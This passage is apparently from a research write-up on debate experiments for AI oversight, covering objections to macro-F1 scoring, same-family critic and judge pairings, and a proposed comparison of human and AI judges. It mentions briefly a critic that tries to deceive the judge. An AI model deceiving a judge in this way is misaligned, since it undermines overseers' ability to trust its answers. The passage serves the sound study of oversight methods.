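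Julian Michael, who led the story debates at New York University, objected in a comment that macro-F1 could favour debate because consultancy makes judges accept more answers. Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three cases with the largest gains. Michael also argued that a critic who is free to agree is closer to a grading aid than an opponent. That limits what we can conclude from the results about a critic that tries to deceive the judge.

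The critic and the judge also came from the same model family in every pairing, so they may miss the same errors. Pairing models from different families would show how much this matters. To test the analogy with people directly, researchers could give human and AI judges the same wrong answers, with and without a search engine. People could have, for example, 5, 20 or 60 minutes, and models could have three lengths of reasoning. If the errors that people missed after an hour were also missed by models with the longest reasoning, experiments on people would be a good guide to which errors AI judges will still miss with more compute.
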